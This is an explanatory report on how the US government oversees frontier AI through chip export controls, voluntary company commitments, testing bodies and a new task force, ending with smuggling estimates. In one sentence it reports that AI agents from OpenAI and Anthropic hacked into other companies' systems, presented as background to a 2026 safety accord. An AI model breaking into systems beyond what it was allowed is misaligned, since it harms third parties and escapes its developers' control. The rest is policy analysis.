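# Government capacity to oversee frontier AI through export controls and voluntary safety commitments

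## What does a government need in order to oversee frontier AI?

For a government, overseeing frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do, judging how dangerous they are, and intervening when necessary. Private companies build these systems. Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and American firms also design most of the chips the systems need. Yet no US federal statute requires a company to get a license before training or releasing an AI model. Federal oversight falls to the executive branch, which relies on legal powers Congress granted for other purposes and on promises it has obtained from the companies.

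The Trump administration presents this as a deliberate choice. At the White House on September 29, 2026, the vice president spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). New York and California, by contrast, have passed laws that regulate frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and by June 2026 there was a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

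### Chips, weights and access

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A frontier model from early 2025 is ordinary by the end of 2026, so a law that defined the frontier by a fixed number would need regular revision. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, is an example of what worries governments. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026), it can detect very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic says it has found thousands.

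A developer makes such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the program predicts the data well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The processing power this requires is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. A developer needs compute to train the model and again every time someone uses it.

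A company in Shanghai that wants the abilities of an American frontier model could get them in three ways, and a government that blocks one leaves the other two open. The company could buy chips and train its own model. It could obtain the weights of an existing model, by theft or because the developer has published them, and run a copy. Or, if the developer accepts it as a customer, it could send questions to the model over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

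The routes also differ in how easily anyone can block them. Chips are physical goods from a handful of manufacturers, and customs officers can stop shipments. Weights are stored in a file that can fit on a portable drive, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte. Once a developer has published that file, nobody can recall it. US government testers have assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, but no test result could have undone the release. Access to a running model is the easiest of the three to adjust. As long as the weights stay secret, the developer can log and filter what customers do, cut someone off, or give a government tester early access.

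In the export rules, "remote access" means renting chips in someone else's data center, not having an account on a chatbot. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced a rule on such rentals on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule deleted the export classification that BIS had created for AI model weights in January 2025 and then declined to enforce. American export law therefore covers more uses of chips than it did a year ago, but it no longer has a category written for weights.

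### Information, expertise and authority

Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions "state capacity." For frontier AI, this requires finding out what exists, judging its risks, and having the legal power to act. Older fields of regulation show what each of these looks like in practice.

A government first needs information about the models it oversees. American drug makers must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of it, so the FDA does not have to know what to ask. An order President Biden signed in October 2023 similarly required AI developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, most of what federal officials learn about an unreleased model has depended on the developer's willingness to tell them.

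A government needs expertise to make sense of the information it receives. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in wide use in Europe. Under the law of the time, the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, found the safety evidence thin and kept asking the company for more until doctors abroad traced thousands of severe birth defects to the drug. A reviewer with the same file and powers but without her training might well have let the drug go on sale.

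Authority is the legal power to act on a judgment. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft in the United States, and the airlines had to obey. But authority is of little use by itself. The FAA could have withheld its approval before the first crash, but it had left much of the certification work to Boeing's staff, and its engineers did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to both accidents.

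Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up voluntary government access to some frontier models before release. Its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The clause limits only how officials may read that section. A later provision preserves whatever authority the law already gives to an agency, so agencies kept any power they already had over AI companies. This is a large part of why export law matters so much to the oversight of frontier AI, even though nobody designed it for supervising domestic software developers.

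### Three families of tools

Export controls were the earliest of these tools, and they give the government authority. BIS can refuse to let a product leave the country, and a company that ships it anyway breaks the law. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip controls are meant to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models. The controls also give the government some information, because an exporter applying for a license has to name the buyer and the intended use. But this authority covers only things that cross a border or go to foreign recipients. A company that trains a model in Texas for American customers, on chips it bought in the United States, needs no export license.

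A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to a government, with no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. These promises mainly help meet the government's need for information, because companies agree to test their models, let outsiders check the results and report what goes wrong. The most recent set is the September 2026 accord, which six US companies signed with Trump and which provides for independent auditors. It followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

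National security institutions supply expertise, especially about hacking. An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks is well placed to judge whether a model can do the same, and it can compare the model with secret methods. Executive Order 14409 draws on this expertise by having the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in the lead instead of a civilian regulator. It warned that developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The definition also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not meet it.

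None of these tools was built to give the government authority over an American company developing a model at home. Ropes & Gray argue that voluntary arrangements tend to become an expected standard of care once most of an industry joins, and that a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. This plausibly makes the lack of authority matter less for a company with government contracts and a public name to protect. It is much less reassuring about a developer that has decided to accept the pressure, which is the one case a licensing law exists for.

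### The US bodies involved

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on exporting goods and technology with both civil and military uses. Of the five bodies described here, only BIS can forbid a transaction under its own rules. It can also issue rules quickly. Its November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, with public comments accepted afterward until January 19, 2027.

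CAISI, the government's main civilian testing center for AI, is also in the Commerce Department, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. In fall 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence." This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let it examine new models before release, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*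 (2026).

CAISI is where the civilian side of the government tries to build expertise. A NIST recruitment page from December 2025, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, sought AI research engineers, biosecurity experts, structural biologists and measurement specialists for offices in San Francisco and Washington. The small center is supposed to test American models for danger, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among its duties.

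The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. It collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It also handles the classified side of AI testing, and its director makes the final decision on whether a model is covered.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021, coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The NSA's director must consult the office's head, Sean Cairncross, before designating a model. Cairncross also helps run the working group on the September 2026 accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

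The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). At a meeting on October 15, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers at that meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

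Michael's assignment, which bears most directly on information, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But Stan also reported that the first meeting did not take up any new laws or rules. Any penalty for late notification will have to come from powers that some agency already has.

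### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

More than half of these events fall in 2026, when the government widened its attention from chips to AI models. The entries on chip rules draw on Morrison Foerster's history, and several on executive action draw on a list by Ropes & Gray. The last entry comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

- **October 2022:** BIS issues its first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China.
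- **July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip rules, and Biden orders developers to report their largest training runs.
- **November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies from several countries make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues a worldwide licensing plan for chips and some model weights; Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order.
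- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the worldwide plan.
- **June 2025:** The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **December 2025:** Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations.
- **March 2026:** The White House proposes a single national standard for AI in place of differing state laws.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic previews Claude Mythos Preview.
- **May 2026:** Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing through CAISI before release.
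- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 2026:** A government letter to Anthropic raises the question of whether export controls can reach an AI model.
- **September 29, 2026:** Trump and six companies sign the accord.
- **October 4, 2026:** Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- **October 15, 2026:** The task force adopts its charter.
- **November 19, 2026:** The BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect.
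- **December 3, 2026:** The six companies agree to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027.

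## How do export controls on AI chips work?

A company that wants to ship AI chips abroad has to work out how powerful the chips are, where they are going, who is buying them and what the buyer will do with them. The answers determine whether it can ship at once or has to apply to BIS for a license. Since November 2026 it may also need to know who will rent the chips once they are running.

### How BIS scores a chip

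The Export Administration Regulations list AI chips under a classification numbered 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls into 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do each second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length roughly offsets this. If a chip's score still varies with length, the highest score counts.

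Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The regulation uses this speed for the calculation. Nvidia's data sheet lists a speed twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros.

BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The area includes only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors, the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024). Without a density test, a designer could replace one powerful chip with several small ones that each stay under the limit. Since November 2023 the classification has had two levels:

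- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fall below all of these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 threshold. The chip measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold.

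But TPP measures only arithmetic. When a model is answering questions, the chip often spends more time waiting for weights to arrive from memory than calculating. Memory bandwidth, the speed of that transfer, is higher on the H20 than on the H100. The speeds in this table are the manufacturers' specifications, and the TPP figures are calculated from them.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
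|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

### When an exporter needs a license

The regulations sort countries into lettered groups. The most important one for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Exporters need a license to send 3A090 chips to any of them. They also need one to send the more powerful 3A090.a chips to a wider set of countries, such as Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan.

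The license requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters therefore need a license to sell to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as they do to sell to its parent.

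Export controls can also depend on how the chips will be used. Some license requirements apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will serve a prohibited purpose. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that they will, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

Under one exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter of certain chips, such as powerful gaming cards, notifies BIS of a shipment to China and waits to see whether the agency objects (BIS describes the notice in its guidance on the 2023 rules).

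Several departments review each application. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS has nine days to refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, an interagency committee takes up the case, and a department that loses there can appeal as far as the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, though time an applicant spends supplying more information may not count.

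BIS publishes a policy for how reviewers should treat each kind of license application. For the best chips going to China, the policy has usually been a "presumption of denial", meaning that the answer is no unless the applicant can show a good reason for an exception. Under "case-by-case" review, there is no default answer. BIS can open or close a market by moving a chip from one policy to the other, without changing the chip's classification.

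### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. A chip can therefore go from Taiwan to a customer in Shenzhen without entering the United States. The US still controls its export through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign-made goods because of how the manufacturer made them.

For advanced chips, the rule applies when a foreign factory uses certain American technology or software, or major equipment made with such technology. Every leading chip factory meets this condition because it buys machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and its customers design chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence. If the finished chip also meets the 3A090 thresholds and is going to a covered destination, the seller needs a license from BIS, whatever the seller's nationality. A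 factory that ignored the rule would risk losing the American tools it depends on, so the rule has force even where American courts have little power.

In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an earlier version of the foreign direct product rule to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC. In December 2024, BIS created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment and new controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. The following month, it extended the version of the rule that covers chips to more destinations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That version now applies worldwide, and the November 2026 rule did not change its scope.

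A factory also has to know what it is making, which can be hard to tell from a customer's design. In January 2025, BIS gave chip factories fixed tests for whether a customer's chip exceeds the limits (BIS, 2025). Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data center chip unless the evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company has its headquarters.

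### Redrawing the line, 2022 to 2025

The first version of the chip controls came on October 7, 2022. It required a license for chips with a processing power score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a transfer rate of exactly 600. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* recounts that restrictions on Nvidia and AMD had already become public on September 1. The October rule supplied the rest of the policy.

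Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, as the consultancy Access Partnership explained in its *Access Alert*. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS presented the changes as a response to comments on the first rule. Nvidia then designed the H20.

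Nvidia designed its chips to comply with the limit BIS had published, as any manufacturer would. But the government was learning about the gaps in its rules from products already on sale, and each correction took about a year or more.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have replaced controls on particular countries with worldwide licensing. Under the January 2025 rule, eighteen close allies could have imported chips fairly freely. Countries under arms embargoes would have remained barred from importing them, and all other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, would have faced a quota.

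The quota was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country for 2025 through 2027, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s, while xAI already had about 100,000 at a single site in Memphis. A government could have doubled its country's quota by making security commitments. Small orders did not count toward the quota. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reported that the White House equated the limit for these orders, 26.9 million TPP, with roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

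This plan would have given the government a lot of information about chip exports. To run a quota, BIS would have needed a running count of the advanced compute going to most countries, and license applicants would have had to state the total TPP of their shipments. But chip companies and governments in the middle tier protested. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

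BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule for another 18 months, and the delay made it unclear whether an older license requirement still applied. The rule had moved the 2023 requirement based on a buyer's headquarters into a new part of the regulations, much of which BIS was no longer enforcing. For a year, exporters asked whether the requirement had survived and had reason to doubt that they needed a license to sell top-end chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary. BIS published guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

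### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. BIS used an "is-informed letter", a private letter that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without public rulemaking. The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. Nvidia said it expected up to $5.5 billion in charges for chips and orders it could no longer use.

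By July the administration had changed its mind, and Nvidia said officials had assured it of licenses. In August Trump said the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, although the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. By TPP, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, which BIS had restricted in April.

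BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the December announcement into a rule on January 15. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial for direct exports from the United States to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Those limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which BIS named along with the H200 as an example of a chip within them, and well below those of Nvidia's B200.

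Applicants must meet many conditions. They must certify that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer. A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States, so a chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have a quota of zero. Applicants must have samples from every shipment tested in the United States by an independent laboratory headquartered there. The buyer must screen its customers. The application must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are.

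BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. The most likely explanation is that BIS wrote the new policy around a specific deal for direct sales, because it is hard to think of a security reason for favoring sales to Shanghai.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who use American chips remain dependent on them, and that the money goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and make enforcement harder. Both arguments could be right. For oversight, it matters that the license policy for one family of chips reversed twice within a year, partly because of trade negotiations and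 revenue.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Malaysia could therefore import H100s and rent them to a customer in Beijing without exporting the chips to China.

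On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill had not become law when BIS acted in November under its existing powers.

BIS got around the old opinion by regulating the delivery of the chips instead of their rental. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going into a data center that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in a D:5 country or Macau. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

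The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer with 760 H100s could do that much computation in about five months. The threshold therefore allows some serious model development, although training a frontier model in late 2026 takes far more computation.

The threshold also covers "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay under it by dividing one system among several buildings. Training one large model across several sites would probably link them. Running copies of a finished model at separate sites would not necessarily do so, and a Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centers and serve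 its users from all of them. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments.

The requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center operator imports chips to serve local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI company in large enough numbers, it needs a license then, even if it bought the chips secondhand. Sellers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. An operator that was already providing this much compute to such customers has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or it will "face future export restrictions."

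BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show someone, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This spares social media and shopping companies with large overseas operations. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and a data center operator may find it hard to tell which a customer is doing.

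The rule also requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip rules.

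The new license requirement is for overseas data centers, so it does not cover chips inside the United States. When a Chinese company rents H100s in Virginia, no chip is exported. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the House bill is meant to cover access to chips in the United States, among other things.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones, and its reasoning is strong. If the purpose is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, it makes little sense to forbid them to buy a chip but let them rent the same one in Malaysia. The agency fears that advanced models could help a hostile government develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the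 committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." That is still true of the B200, but hardly of the H200, for which exporters have been able to seek licenses since January.

The chip industry's general objection to export controls is that they reduce revenue. In comments on an earlier chip rule, the trade group SIA (2024) wrote that overseas markets account for 75% of American semiconductor sales, and that companies need this revenue to fund research. By this argument, controls that push foreign customers toward other suppliers weaken the American lead that the controls are meant to protect. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warned before the November rule that closing loopholes in the controls could unintentionally hold back AI innovation. These are reasonable concerns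 about controls in general, but neither source estimates what restricting rentals would cost.

Morrison Foerster says that in the rule, BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions might reasonably object that the government now sees its old contracts differently.

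*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS put the 132-page rule into force before taking comments. The Export Control Reform Act allows this, and there is a good reason for it, since advance notice would have given buyers time to stock up. But data center operators therefore could not point out problems with the definition of linked data centers before the rule took effect.

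A BIS press release (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS's licensing staff now have to apply a long, technical rule that their agency attributes to others.

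### What the government learns from a license application

An ordinary application identifies the buyer, the final recipient, the location and the intended use, as well as the type, number and value of the chips. BIS estimates that the form takes about half an hour to fill in. An H200 application must also include the chip's specifications, American sales figures, the buyer's security measures and a list of remote users. Under the November rule, exporters and data centers now also have to investigate who owns their customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described data centers as being on the "front lines" of national security law. The government gets much of its information from companies that would lose business by reporting problems.

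Even in a complete and honest application, which covers the chips and the customer, applicants do not have to name the models the customer will train, say how capable those models are, or submit any safety tests. The State, Defense and Energy officials who review the application can judge whether a buyer has ties to a foreign military, but they have no model to examine. If a data center in Malaysia applied to serve a Chinese developer with 5,000 H100s, BIS could learn the developer's name, its parent company and the size of the order. The data center could truthfully describe the use as "AI model training" whether the developer was building a translation system or a model that breaks into computer networks.

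## Can the government track where controlled chips go?

When BIS approves a license, it knows where the chips are supposed to go, but not whether they arrive or stay there. Smugglers never apply for a license. Enforcement is therefore a direct test of state capacity. Chips are fairly easy to track, and easier than model weights, because an eight-chip AI server weighs more than 100 kilograms, has a serial number and comes from one of a small number of manufacturers.

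### How BIS learns of a violation

License conditions give BIS some information about where chips go, but only when someone has applied for a license. BIS can require an exporter to report deliveries or a buyer to accept inspections, and it can punish anyone who breaks the terms.

BIS also conducts end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer is using them. The officer has no police powers abroad and needs the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can start restricting exports to a buyer if the host government blocks a check for 60 days. Even a successful check shows only that the chips were there on the day of the visit.

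Companies supply tips, sometimes about themselves, because BIS reduces penalties for those who come forward. In October 2024 TSMC alerted American officials to a possible violation involving chips it had made. Analysts can also search customs records, in which exporters must declare what they are shipping, what it is worth and who will receive it, for new companies that buy more servers than they could plausibly run. But smugglers fill out these declarations themselves and can falsify them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that Chinese chip sellers told reporters about labeling shipments as tea or toys.

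Criminal investigations produce the best evidence, but they are slow. Agents with a warrant can read messages and follow bank transfers if the people and banks are within reach of American courts.

### Staff and money

In fiscal 2026, BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials stationed overseas and a budget of $122 million. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave these figures in his July 2026 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*. The administration asked for $301 million for fiscal 2027, enough for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Kessler said the agents had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger."

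Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a spending bill on May 13. The bill would give BIS as a whole $450 million, $215 million more than in fiscal 2026, according to the committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The added money would cover all the increases Kessler described for enforcement, licensing and tariff investigations, which total about $211 million.

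On September 1, Congress cleared a stopgap that funds the government through December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such measures generally hold agencies at existing funding levels. The regular spending bills were still incomplete on November 30, and Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). BIS began enforcing its November rule on overseas data centers while still waiting for the agents it had requested in the spring.

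### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has a count of smuggled AI chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, order in bulk from server makers and divert part of each order. The researchers chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, then ran the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

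CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

In *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI made a broader estimate. Its central figure is 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled into China through the end of 2025, meaning chips with the combined arithmetic speed of 660,000 H100s. That would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch estimated the total in two ways. It added up alleged diversions outside China, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and got about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the volume each one handles and got about 700,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had estimated a lower number for the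 same two years.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among these estimates is limited evidence of their accuracy because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three depend on overlapping news reports. The most important number in Epoch's diversion model, the share of smuggling that is detected, is close to a guess. Epoch used a range of 10% to 80% with a midpoint of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With everything else held fixed, the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection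 rate as at 80%.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list's total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. One is an indictment of people who worked for the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million of those servers reached China in April and May 2025. The other is the investigation of Megaspeed in Singapore. Neither case had produced a conviction when Epoch published its estimate.

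Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on journalists to find it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since a seller in Malaysia has a reason to hide such a shipment, while a buyer in China, where possessing the chips is legal, has much less reason to. But countries often record the same trade differently, and the customs category for servers does not show which chips they contain.

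Smuggling seems large enough to matter. None of these methods can determine whether it supplied a tenth of China's AI compute or more than half, and the answer would change how anyone judges the controls.

### Hao Global, from purchase to delivery

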